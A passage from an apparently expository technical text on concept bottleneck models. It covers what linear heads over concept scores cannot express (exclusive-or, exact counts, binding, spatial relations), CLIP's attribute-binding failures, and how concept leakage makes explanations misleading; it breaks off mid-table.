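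They also measured how much more than a weighted sum a rule requires. Suppose the sum can include terms for combinations of inputs, such as a term that is 1 when two concepts are both present. The *order* of a rule is the size of the largest combination it needs. Rules such as "and" and "at least k" have order 1. Exclusive-or has order 2. "Exactly k" also has order 2, because the score −(N − k)² is zero when N equals k and negative otherwise, and N² requires only terms for single concepts and pairs.

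Parity has order n, the highest possible. Suppose each term involves at most K concepts. By symmetry, all terms of the same size can have the same weight. When N concepts are present, the number of groups of j present concepts is a polynomial of degree j in N, so the total score is a polynomial in N of degree at most K. For parity, the score must switch between positive and not positive at each of the n steps from N = 0 to N = n. A polynomial needs degree at least n to do that, so at least one term must involve all n concepts.

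Minsky and Papert (1969) made these results part of the theory in *Perceptrons*. The book is named after a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s. The machine adds up weighted evidence from simple features of a picture and compares the total with a cutoff. A two-class linear head does the same with named concepts as its features. Researchers already knew that a perceptron would find suitable weights if any existed, so it was natural to ask when they exist.

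Most of the book's results concern patterns larger than exclusive-or, the example people often remember it for. In *Reading Perceptrons*, Liu (2023) goes through the book's theorems and describes its mathematical part as a theory of two-layer machines, without any experiments. The main question is how large the combinations in the first layer must be for a weighted sum in the second to recognise properties such as parity, or whether a figure is connected. The answers apply to concept heads because the mathematics depends only on the zeros and ones that enter the sum.

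### One from each group

A rule can also fail without containing an exclusive-or. Suppose a doctor diagnoses an illness when a patient has fever or chills, and also has a cough or breathlessness. Each half of the rule is an "or", which a linear head can express, and an "and" joins the halves. Consider four patients:

| Patient | Fever | Chills | Cough | Breathlessness | Illness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
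| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The midpoint between A and B and the midpoint between C and D are both 0.5 for every symptom, so the rule is not linearly separable. It contains no exclusive-or, because an additional symptom never turns a "yes" into a "no". A weighted sum can score two symptoms from the same group differently from two that complement each other only if some symptoms have larger weights, and here any such weights misclassify at least one of the four patients.

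Minsky and Papert's "one-in-a-box" theorem shows that if there are m groups of 4m² inputs each, the rule "at least one from every group" has order m or higher. So even when a sum may include combinations of concepts, the size of those combinations has to grow with the number of groups. This matters because diagnostic checklists often ask for findings from several groups. A linear head can follow a checklist that asks for any three findings from one list, but in general it can't follow one that asks for a finding from each of two lists.

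### Presence flags and counts

When a model with a linear head fails to count, the problem may lie in its concepts or in its head.

The toy images of Turan and colleagues contain up to four squares and circles in orange or blue. An image-level concept such as "blue shape present" is 1 for an image with one blue shape and also for an image with three. If the concept layer has only image-level concepts and the others match as well, the head receives the same input for both images, so any head, linear or not, must put them in the same class. More detailed concepts recover only part of the count. If "blue square present" and "blue circle present" are both 1, there are at least two blue shapes, but two blue squares give the same concept values as one.

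Now suppose the concept layer contains the number of blue shapes itself, from 0 to 4. Nothing is lost, and a linear head can pick out images with at least two blue shapes by using the score N − 1.5. It still can't separate images with exactly one blue shape from all the rest. With weight w and constant b, the counts 0, 1 and 2 would require

b ≤ 0, w + b > 0 and 2w + b ≤ 0

Adding the first and third conditions gives 2w + 2b ≤ 0, while doubling the second gives 2w + 2b > 0. In the midpoint test, the negative counts 0 and 2 average to 1, which is the positive count. If the concepts encode the number of blue shapes, a more flexible head can solve this task.

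Giving the head a slot for each object, as Turan and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem if an object can appear in any slot. Consider four images with two squares each:

- blue in the first slot, orange in the second
- orange in the first slot, blue in the second
- blue in both slots
- orange in both slots

Only the first two images have exactly one blue shape. Across each pair, every slot holds a blue square once and an orange square once, so the two pairs have the same midpoint in every entry, including the entries for shape and for whether a slot is occupied.

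If two cases in a dataset have identical concept values but different classes, the concepts lack the information needed to tell them apart, and no head can classify both correctly. If there are no such pairs, the concepts determine the class of every case in the data, and a sufficiently flexible head could in principle classify them all correctly. Any errors a linear head makes on the true concept values are then due to its form or its training.

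### One output per count

A linear head can recognise an exact count under some groupings of the classes but not others.

Suppose the task is to say how many blue shapes an image contains, with one class for each number. Let the head's score for class k be

s(k) = kN − k²/2

This is a weighted sum, because k is fixed for each class. The weight is k and the constant is −k²/2. The scores for all five classes are:

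| True count N | s(0) | s(1) | s(2) | s(3) | s(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −0.5 | −2 | −4.5 | −8 |
| 1 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | **2** | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | **4.5** | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | **8** |

The right class has the highest score in every row. This works for any range of counts because the formula equals N²/2 − (N − k)²/2. The first term is the same for all classes, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. The second term subtracts half the squared distance between k and the true count, which is zero only for the right class.

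So the head can recognise "exactly one", even with only three classes, "none", "exactly one" and "two or more", if their scores are 0, N − 0.5 and 2N − 2. It fails when "none" and "two or more" are merged into a single class, "not exactly one", because that class would include counts both below and above one.

*Linear Models for Classification* proves that if a linear head with any number of classes puts two points in the same class, it also puts every point on the straight line between them in that class. At both ends, that class has a higher score than every other class. Along the line, each class's score is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, so the same class still has the highest score. A linear head therefore cannot put the counts 0 and 2 in a class that excludes 1.

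The same reasoning applies to exclusive-or with two concepts. A linear head can tell apart "neither", "exactly one" and "both" when each is its own class, because these are the counts 0, 1 and 2. It fails only if "neither" and "both" have to share a class.

*Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (Beygelzimer, Pál and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes weak from strong linear separability. Data are *weakly* linearly separable if a set of linear scores, one per class, always ranks the right class first. They are *strongly* linearly separable if each class can also be separated from all the others by a single cutoff on a weighted sum. The two definitions agree for two classes, but with three or more, data can be weakly separable without being strongly separable, as with the counts "none", "exactly one" and "two or more". A head with one output per class requires only weak separability, while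 a separate yes-or-no head for "exactly one" requires a single cutoff that separates that class from the rest.

A designer could therefore keep such classes apart during training and merge them afterwards. The head predicts "none", "exactly one" or "two or more", and a fixed table converts "exactly one" to "yes" and the other two to "no". The complete procedure is no longer a linear head for the two-class task, because picking the highest-scoring class and then renaming it is not a weighted sum. But a user can still read all the weights, and the table is simple. The method requires training labels for the finer classes, which someone with only "yes" and "no" labels would have to work out from the concept values.

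### Published examples

Papers that argue for more powerful heads often illustrate the limits of linear ones with everyday examples, some of which are linearly separable.

Turan and colleagues write that a linear classifier is not always sufficient, giving the example of an illness that requires three out of five symptoms. If this means at least three, a linear classifier can solve the task by weighting the symptoms equally and predicting the illness when N − 2.5 is positive, where N is the number of symptoms present. The classifier's cutoff produces the jump from "no" to "yes" between two and three symptoms, so the relationship between the number of symptoms and the illness doesn't have to be a straight line. The example would work if the illness required exactly three symptoms, but that would be a strange rule for an illness.

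Their other everyday example is crop yield, which they describe as the product of rain and soil fertility. Suppose a harvest is good when the product is above 5. Fields with rain and fertility of (4, 1) and (1, 4) both have a yield of 4 and fail. Their midpoint is (2.5, 2.5), and a field with those values has a yield of 6.25 and passes. No weighted sum of the two values can follow this rule. However, the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the rule is the same as

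log(rain) + log(fertility) > log(5)

which is linear if the concept layer reports logarithms. This requires both values to be above zero, but the concepts keep their names and the head stays linear. If the concepts are just "enough rain" and "fertile soil", their product is a plain "and", and no logarithms are necessary. The example is therefore about the scale on which a concept is measured.

Rescaling the concepts doesn't help a linear head express exclusive-or. A hard concept is either 0 or 1, and rescaling replaces those values with two other numbers. Changing the concept's weight and the constant has the same effect, so the head can't express any more rules than before. To express exclusive-or, it needs a new input that depends on both concepts together, such as their product.

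The two tasks that Turan and colleagues tested are sound examples of the limits of a linear head. One is to separate images with exactly one blue shape from all others, which puts images with none and images with two or more in the same class. The other is to find images that contain either an orange square or a blue circle, but not both. The researchers' proposed remedy shows that they mean this exclusive "or", because it adds a concept called "orange square and no blue circle", and its counterpart. Given only the image-level concepts "orange square present" and "blue circle present", a linear head can express an inclusive "or" but not an exclusive one. Their detector instead reports shape and colour separately for each object, which adds another difficulty. On both tasks, the linear head was much less accurate than a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 16 units.

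Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2026), in *LogicCBMs*, use the arctic fox, which has white or brown fur depending on the conditions around it. They call this an exclusive-or and conclude that a concept-based model has to go beyond a linear layer to capture it. Whether it does depends on the other animals in the data:

| White fur | Brown fur | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | arctic fox |
| 0 | 1 | arctic fox |
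| 0 | 0 | something else |
| 1 | 1 | depends on the data |

If no animal in the data has both colours, the last row never occurs, and the score white + brown − 0.5 identifies the fox. The same score works if animals with both colours are also foxes. This is quite likely, because an arctic fox changing its coat can have patches of white and brown. An exclusive-or would reject such a fox, so a plain "or" would be a better rule.

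Identifying the fox requires an exclusive-or only if animals with both colours have another label, and even then a linear head may be enough. Suppose the dataset contains black cats, which have neither colour, and brown-and-white dogs, which have both. If "cat" and "dog" are separate classes, a linear head can separate all three animals with the scores 0 for the cat, white + brown − 0.5 for the fox and 2 × (white + brown) − 2 for the dog. It fails only if a single class, such as "not an arctic fox", includes both cats and dogs, and no other concept distinguishes them from the fox. A concept such as "floppy ears" or "long snout" might do so.

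Vemuri and colleagues also show two rules that their model learned from bird photographs. The model has an additional layer that combines pairs of concepts by one of 16 logical operations. For the ringed kingfisher, it learned that a spotted wing implies black upper parts. An implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so a linear head can express it with the score

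black upper parts − spotted wing + 0.5

which is negative only for a bird with a spotted wing and no black upper parts. For the grasshopper sparrow, the model learned an exclusive-or between a grey primary colour and an olive belly. This one is beyond a single weighted sum of the two concepts, provided that all four combinations occur. But that the model used the operation doesn't prove that it needed it. Vemuri and colleagues paired the concepts at random, after finding that learned pairs did no better, and the final prediction adds up many such combinations. A linear head that uses all the concepts might separate the sparrow from the other species in a different way.

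Their computer-drawn scenes are a more convincing case because the researchers chose the rules themselves. In one class, exactly one of two shapes is present. In each of two other classes, a scene has either both shapes or neither. A third shape is present in one of these two classes and absent from the other. Since each of them includes scenes with both shapes and scenes with neither, a linear head that receives only the presence of the three shapes cannot separate all the classes, however accurately the model detects the shapes.

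## Unordered objects and the relations between them

A list of the shapes and colours in a scene does not record which shape has which colour or where the objects are. A class can depend on either, as with scenes that contain a red cube or scenes that have a cube to the left of a sphere. To recognise such a class, a model needs a concept layer that describes each object separately.

### One slot per object

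The toy detector of Turan and colleagues does this with slots. Suppose a scene has two objects, and each slot records an object's colour, shape and horizontal position, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. A red cube on the left and a blue sphere on the right give these slots:

| | Red | Blue | Cube | Sphere | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Slot 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

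The head receives these ten numbers as a single row. Swapping the slots produces a different row for the same scene, and nothing in the picture makes the cube the "first" object. A detector may still order the objects. For example, *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) ranks candidate objects by its object finder's confidence in each. But the same two objects can then appear in either order, depending on which is easier to find.

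A rule is *permutation-invariant* if reordering the objects never changes its answer. "There is a red cube" is permutation-invariant, but "the object in slot 1 is red" is not. Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*, write this property as F(σ·x) = F(x) for every reordering σ. Their σ reorders single numbers, while here it reorders whole slots, so each object keeps its properties.

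A linear head has a separate weight for every entry of every slot, so it could give "red" a weight of 3 in slot 1 and 1 in slot 2. But varying the weights between slots doesn't let the head follow any permutation-invariant rule that it couldn't follow with the same weights in every slot.

### Averaging the weights over all orderings

Suppose there are n slots with k entries each. Let x(i,j) be entry j of slot i, w(i,j) its weight, and b the constant. Suppose a two-class rule is permutation-invariant and the head classifies every scene correctly in every ordering of its slots. The proof has four steps.

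1. Take any scene and list its n! orderings. The rule puts them all in the same class, and the head is always right. The n! scores are therefore all above zero if the class is positive, and all zero or below if it is negative.
2. The average of these scores is on the same side of the cutoff as the scores themselves.
3. Across the n! orderings, each object occupies each slot equally often. On average, its entry j therefore has the weight w̄(j) = [w(1,j) + … + w(n,j)]/n, whichever slot the object started in.
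4. Adding up all objects and entries, the average score is

w̄(1)·N(1) + … + w̄(k)·N(k) + b

where N(j) is the total of entry j over all slots.

This average is the score of a linear head with the same weights in every slot. That head classifies every scene correctly (step 2). It uses only the totals N(j), or *pooled counts*, such as the number of red objects and the number of cubes.

For example, a head for "at least one blue object" might give "blue" a weight of 3 in slot 1 and 1 in slot 2, with a constant of −0.5. A single blue object then scores 2.5 in slot 1 and 0.5 in slot 2. Averaging the weights makes both 2, so the object scores 1.5 in either slot. The score is still 3.5 for two blue objects and −0.5 for none.

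The converse also holds, because any weighted sum of pooled counts is a linear head that uses the same weights for every slot. So when objects can arrive in any order, a linear head over slots can express exactly the same permutation-invariant rules as a linear head over pooled counts, even though the slots contain more information.

This is an application of the group-invariance theorem that Minsky and Papert proved in 1967. Their version is about yes-or-no features of any kind, and it has three conditions:

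- The reorderings form a finite group.
- Every reordering turns each feature in the set into another feature in the set.
- The rule is unchanged by the reorderings, and some weighted sum of the features with a cutoff expresses it.

By the theorem, the rule can then be written as a weighted sum that gives equal weights to features that can be turned into one another. A corollary rewrites this sum using the number of features of each type that are present. For slots, the features are statements such as "slot 2 is red", the types are the properties, and the numbers are the pooled counts. *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons* restates the theorem and explicitly requires one feature that is always true, which corresponds to the head's constant b.

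The proof above works for any numbers, so it also covers soft scores and positions, for which N(j) is a sum instead of a count. Applying the same argument to the difference between two class scores extends it to more than two classes. But the proof requires that every ordering can occur. If the detector always puts the leftmost object first, the head receives only one ordering of each scene, and unequal weights can be useful.

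A linear head can still make some comparisons between groups of objects. For example, "more cubes than spheres" is linear, with the score N(cube) − N(sphere). But joining two such rules with "and" can produce a rule that a linear head can't compute, such as "more cubes than spheres and more cylinders than spheres". Two cubes with one cylinder satisfy this rule, as do one cube with two cylinders, but three cubes alone or three cylinders alone do not. Both pairs of scenes average 1.5 cubes, 1.5 cylinders and no spheres, so the rule fails the midpoint test. Minsky and Papert showed that when two rules like these are joined, a weighted sum may need terms that combine arbitrarily many inputs, even though each rule alone needs only single inputs.

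### Which colour belongs to which shape

A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere has the same pooled counts as a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. Each has one red object, one blue object, one cube and one sphere. A linear head over unordered slots therefore cannot tell the two scenes apart in every ordering of the slots.

The slots contain the answer, since only the first scene has a slot with a 1 for both "red" and "cube". Multiplying these two entries within each slot and adding the products across slots gives 1 for the first scene and 0 for the second. A weighted sum of the original entries doesn't include these products.

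Linking properties to the right objects is known as *binding*. In these scenes, it is another form of the "both or neither" rule, because the red object is the cube exactly when slot 1 is both red and a cube, or neither. A linear head can get at most three of the four arrangements right. If the arrangements are equally common, that is 75% accuracy, so a result well above chance does not show that a head has solved the binding problem.

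With the image-level concepts "red present", "blue present", "cube present" and "sphere present", both scenes give the row 1, 1, 1, 1, so no head can distinguish them, however flexible.

### Both objects have the same colour

Suppose there are two objects, each red or blue, and the rule is that their colours match. If we represent each case by its counts of red and blue objects, the positive cases are (2,0) and (0,2). Their average is (1,1), which is the negative case, so no linear head on these counts can express the rule.

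Unlike in the binding example, the pooled counts determine the class. The sum of their squares is 4 when the colours match and 2 when they differ, so a head that could square its inputs would solve the task. Putting the objects in a fixed order does not help a linear head, because the rule then becomes "both or neither" for the concepts "slot 1 is red" and "slot 2 is red".

Separate outputs help, as they did with exact counts. The head can have one class for each matching colour, with a score of twice the number of objects of that colour, and a class "different" with a constant score of 3. Two red objects give "both red" a score of 4, so it wins. With one red and one blue object, "both red" and "both blue" each score 2, so "different" wins. This works for any number of colours, and a fixed table can then merge the matching classes into one.

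### The cube is left of the sphere

With unordered slots, a linear head also fails when every scene has one cube and one sphere and the class is whether the cube is further left. If the cube is at 0.2 and the sphere at 0.8, the class is yes, and if they trade places, it is no. Both scenes have one cube, one sphere and a total position of 1.0, so the head cannot tell them apart.

If the detector always puts the cube in slot 1 and the sphere in slot 2, the rule becomes linear:

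position in slot 2 − position in slot 1

This score is above zero exactly when the cube is further left. The same arrangement solves the binding problem, because "the cube is red" becomes a single entry, "slot 1 is red".

Sorting the objects from left to right also works for this rule, since the head only has to check whether slot 1 contains the cube. It does not work for "the cube is above the sphere", because the cube can still be in either slot. The useful order therefore depends on the rule. Assigning a slot to each shape is ambiguous when a scene has two cubes. Set and graph networks do not need an order, but they are not linear heads.

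### Relational bottlenecks pass on different information

A model could also compare the objects before the bottleneck and pass on only the results. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a *relational bottleneck* as any mechanism that lets only relations between objects through to later reasoning. In the paper's example, the sequences "dog, cat, dog" and "plane, car, plane" look the same after the bottleneck, because the first and third objects match in each sequence and the second differs.

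The later steps receive r(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each pair of different objects, where r is a function that compares the two. A common choice for r is the inner product, which multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results. Applied to the colour entries of two slots, it gives 1 if the colours match and 0 if they differ. A linear head can then use "both objects have the same colour" directly as a single input. For relations with a direction, such as "left of", the network encodes the two objects differently before comparing them.

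A concept bottleneck passes the properties of objects to the head, which has to make any comparisons itself. A relational bottleneck passes on only the comparisons. If the only relations are "same colour" and "same shape", a red cube with a blue sphere looks identical to a blue cube with a red sphere, since both relations are false in both scenes. Relational bottlenecks are also not designed to be readable. The networks that Webb and colleagues review learn which features to compare, so the resulting numbers need not match any named relation.

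The main advantage of this design is that what a network learns applies to new objects. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network, one of those reviewed, learned relational patterns from as few as four examples and applied them to shapes absent from its training data. Comparable networks without the bottleneck needed roughly ten times as much training data and generalised less well.

### Finding the cause of a failure

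When a concept bottleneck model misclassifies scenes with several objects, there are three possible causes, and each has its own test.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The head cannot use the information it has | "Same colour" from pooled counts | With true concept values, a flexible head succeeds but the best linear head fails |
| The concept vector lacks the information | Swapped colours with image-level concepts | Two cases have the same true concept values but different classes |
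| The detector is wrong | A high score for "red cube" when the cube is blue and a sphere is red | Replacing the detected values with true ones corrects the class |

It makes sense to check the detector first, since its errors can hide the other two causes. If the model still makes mistakes when given the true concept values, the next step is to group the cases with identical values. The number of cases outside their group's most common class, added up over all groups, is the smallest number of errors that any head could make on these data.

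If that number is zero or close to it, the linear head is the likely cause. For unordered slots, the averaging proof provides a quick check. If two scenes have the same pooled counts but different classes, no linear head can classify both correctly in every ordering. The head may still fail when no such pair exists, as it does with "same colour". Linear programming can settle the question, because it either finds suitable weights or proves that none exist. If a flexible head succeeds, the concepts contain enough information, but if it fails, it may have had too little training data.

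In Turan and colleagues' toy experiment, the small perceptron trained on 4,000 examples solved both tasks almost completely, so the slots contained the necessary information. Because they assumed perfect detection, the linear head's errors came from the head itself.

### Whether CLIP keeps properties with their objects

Many concept detectors rely on CLIP's similarity scores between images and concept names. Adding the concept "red cube" helps only if its score drops when the cube is blue and something else is red.

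In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered "bag of words". It detects that an image contains orange, blue, a square and a triangle, but often fails to identify which shape is orange. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) gives a visual example in which the prompt "a green square" splits CLIP's attention between a red square and a green circle, although neither matches the prompt.

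Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated the earlier test, in which CLIP has to choose between a correct caption and one with the properties swapped. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple solids, and 51% and 50% on two sets of synthetic animal scenes, compared with 50% for guessing.

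However, they also found that CLIP's image vectors contain the missing information. For each type of object, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour from the image vector alone. The probes picked the correct colour out of eight in 96% of CLEVR test cases. Probes on a network trained to recognise colours without linking them to objects reached only 66%. When the researchers added more objects to the scenes, accuracy on CLIP's image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

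Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image and text vectors both represent binding, but in ways that do not match. When they multiplied the text vectors by a single learned matrix, accuracy on swapped captions rose to 95% on CLEVR. A concept detector that relies on CLIP's original similarities is therefore affected by the mismatch, while one trained on CLIP's image vectors with labels for each object might avoid it.

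A linear probe can recover binding from CLIP's vectors, though a linear head over slots cannot, because these vectors are not rows of separate colour and shape entries and can contain directions for whole combinations such as "red cube". In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found evidence of such directions. CLIP's vector for a scene is approximately a sum of one vector per object. When they subtracted the part attributable to individual colours and shapes, probe accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for single concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for whole objects.

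These object vectors do not seem to follow a simple pattern. Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. Single concepts were usually recognisable in the predicted vectors, but object recognition never exceeded 20% for image vectors. If each combination has its own arbitrary code, the image and text halves of CLIP are unlikely to use the same code for a new one. This may explain why the two halves disagree, though the experiment does not prove it.

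This type of model can avoid the problem. The same researchers trained similar models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and these learned to recognise combinations that were not in their training data. With 400 possible objects, the training data had to include about half of them, and with 2,500 or more, about 30%. The researchers then tried to reproduce the models' scene vectors with simple formulas. A formula that only adds up a vector for each colour and shape failed at object recognition, as the averaging proof would suggest, because it gives swapped scenes the same total. Including products of the colour and shape vectors in the formula solved this.

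Another remedy is to show CLIP one object at a time. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, built a test from pairs of CLEVR scenes that differ only by a swap, each with its own caption. A model succeeds on a pair only if it matches both images and both captions correctly. They compared the usual method, which matches the whole image with the whole caption, with one that cuts the image into crops and matches each phrase, such as "black cat", with the most similar crop. The models themselves were unchanged. These are the percentages of pairs solved by CLIP and by the largest versions of two newer models:

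| Model | Whole image, average | Crops, average | Crops, colour | Crops, material | Crops, size | Crops, quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

Random similarity scores would solve one pair in six, or about 17%, so the whole-image results are worse than chance. This can happen when some images or captions get high scores whatever they are matched with. If each score were one number for the image plus one for the caption, the two correct matches would have the same total as the two wrong ones, and the model could never solve a pair.

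The crops work much like slots, and they largely solve the problem for colour and, in the newer models, for material. Accuracy on size and quantity stays near or below chance. A crop of a single object cannot show how many objects there are, and it may not show how large the object is compared with the others. Miranda and colleagues tuned the crop settings on scenes of the same kind, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

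Binding errors also occur with objects other than computer-drawn solids. Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, tested 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families on realistic generated images of everyday objects. All of them made binding errors with colours and positions, although SigLIP models did better than CLIP models. Captions that repeated an object or a colour also misled the models. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, such a caption might be "a red cube and a red sphere". These mistakes show a problem beyond binding, because even a perfect bag-of-words model would reject this caption, which contains "red" twice and lacks "blue".

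CLIP can also be wrong about a single concept. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images in which a concept was visible with images of the same class in which it was not. On photographs of birds and monuments, the average scores were almost identical, and images without the concept often scored higher than images with it (failure rates of 40–50%). In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) similarly report that scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rise together in images of cats. The "tail" score is high even for photographs that show only a cat's face. A head that gives this score a positive weight responds to signs of a cat, whether or not a tail is visible.

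## Whether the prediction rests on the named concepts

A useful concept score doesn't prove that the model uses the concept, as CLIP's "tail" scores for cats illustrate. A score can be right about its concept and also carry extra information about the class, which is known as *leakage*. Or the detector may have learned something other than the named concept. In both cases, the model can classify well while its explanation misleads the user.

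### How leakage lets a linear head compute exclusive-or

No linear head can compute the exclusive-or of two hard concepts. With soft scores it can, if the scores deviate from 0 and 1 in a helpful way. Suppose a detector returns these scores:

| True concepts | Exactly one present? | Detector's scores | Sum of scores | Sum of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | yes | 0.99, 0.40 | 1.39 | 1 |
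| 0, 1 | yes | 0.40, 0.99 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | no | 0.51, 0.51 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 0, 0 | no | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

Every score rounds to the correct value, so a user who checks the concepts finds no mistakes. A linear head that answers "yes" when the sum of the scores is above 1.2 gets all four cases right. In an exclusive-or, each concept counts against the class when the other is present, but the head's weights are both 1, which suggests that each concept always counts in favour of the class.

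The same head gets only the last case right when given the true values, so accurate corrections introduce errors. In the first case, changing 0.99 to 1 leaves the answer at "yes", but then changing 0.40 to 0 lowers the sum to 1 and produces a wrong "no".

The trick works because each score also depends on the other concept. When the first concept is present, its score is 0.99 if the second is absent and 0.51 if the second is also present. The detector does the part of the calculation that the head cannot do, and the head's weights don't show that part. Joint training can favor such scores because, when λ is small, the drop in task loss outweighs the rise in concept loss.

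Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept c, its score ĉ and the class y, their measure of leakage from the class is

[I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)

or zero if this is negative. I is the mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. If the four cases above are equally common, the true value of one concept reveals nothing about the exclusive-or, so I(c; y) is zero. But the score of that concept takes a different value in each case, so it reveals the class completely. The measure is 1, its maximum. A second measure compares pairs of concepts in the same way to find information that one score carries about another concept. It is also 1 here.

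### The first experiments

Two papers from 2021 showed that leakage occurs in practice. In one of them, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models with only one of the ten clinical concepts. For comparison, they trained a head on the true values of that concept, and its error in the arthritis grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The single concept score in these models must have contained much more information than the concept's true value.

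Sequential and independent models did about as well as the true concept values, so Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended. They also found that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a score, covered the whole bird for "wing pattern" under both joint and independent training. The maps are weaker evidence because the researchers suspect that saliency methods may be unsuitable for concept models.

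Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the detector learned without any knowledge of the task. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a detector for the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". Since no remaining image showed a four or a five, the concepts' true values could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a neural network that received the detector's two probabilities told them apart with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a higher "is 4" probability than one that does not, and these small differences contain information about which digit it is.

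In a second experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. When exactly one of those two is present, the third concept decides the class, so the true values of the two labeled concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model an extra unlabeled unit to hold the third concept. The unit did not reliably capture it, and information about the third concept continued to leak into the other scores.

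According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), Havasi and colleagues (2022) traced leakage to tasks in which the concepts do not fully determine the class. As remedies, they proposed rounding each concept before it reaches the head and using an *autoregressive* model, which predicts the concepts one after another to account for connections between them.

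### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues tested four causes of leakage. The first is weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as they raised λ but never reached zero, and very high values of λ sometimes increased it again or harmed the class predictions.

Leakage can also occur when a concept's score can carry more information than a yes-or-no answer requires. Models that used logits leaked more than models that used probabilities. *Concept embedding models* can carry even more information because they represent each concept by a vector. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy on the bird photographs after losing up to 90% of their concepts.

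A third cause of leakage is an incomplete list of concepts. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three levels of λ. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

The fourth cause of leakage is a head that cannot express the rule. Models with a linear head were given either a rule that a linear head can follow or a modified version meant to be too complex for it. The modified rule led to more leakage in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not prevent it.

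One of the three modified rules does not fit this description, however. For a small synthetic dataset, the class is positive when

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ ≥ 2

This is the same as "the third concept and at least one of the first two", which a linear head can express with the score c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ − 2.5. But Parisini and colleagues report that a linear head trained on the true concepts reached only 68.7%. Either the training failed or the experiment used a formula other than the printed one. The rules for their two image datasets fail the midpoint test, and linear heads trained on the true concepts reached 80.7% and 85.9% on them. Even without the doubtful dataset, leakage increased in at least four of the remaining six comparisons.

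A linear head can therefore make the concept scores less trustworthy. If the head can't represent the rule that links concepts to labels, training pushes the detector to compensate by encoding extra information about the label in the concept scores. Parisini and colleagues expect this leakage to cancel part of the benefit of readable weights.

Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal leakage. On Shapes3d, the set of computer-drawn scenes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models that both detected every concept and predicted every class correctly. When they replaced all the scores with the true concept values, the model with a λ of 0.1 still matched a head trained on true values, while the model with a λ of 0.01 fell 67 points below it. Such a drop proves leakage, but some models leak without showing one. Concept embedding models can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections, partly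 because they are trained with such corrections.

### Hard concepts and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts, so that the head receives only zeros and ones. A detector can then pass on extra information only by getting some concepts wrong, and a person can notice those errors. In the exclusive-or example, rounding the concepts restores the four original rows, so the linear head fails again.

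A model with many concepts can make many errors. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, captured more about handwritten digits than one might expect. They conclude that leakage may always be a problem for concept detectors that nobody can inspect.

Hard concepts can also reduce accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared several designs on the bird photographs and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs:

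| Model | Birds, share correct | Animals, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 91.9% | 89.3% |
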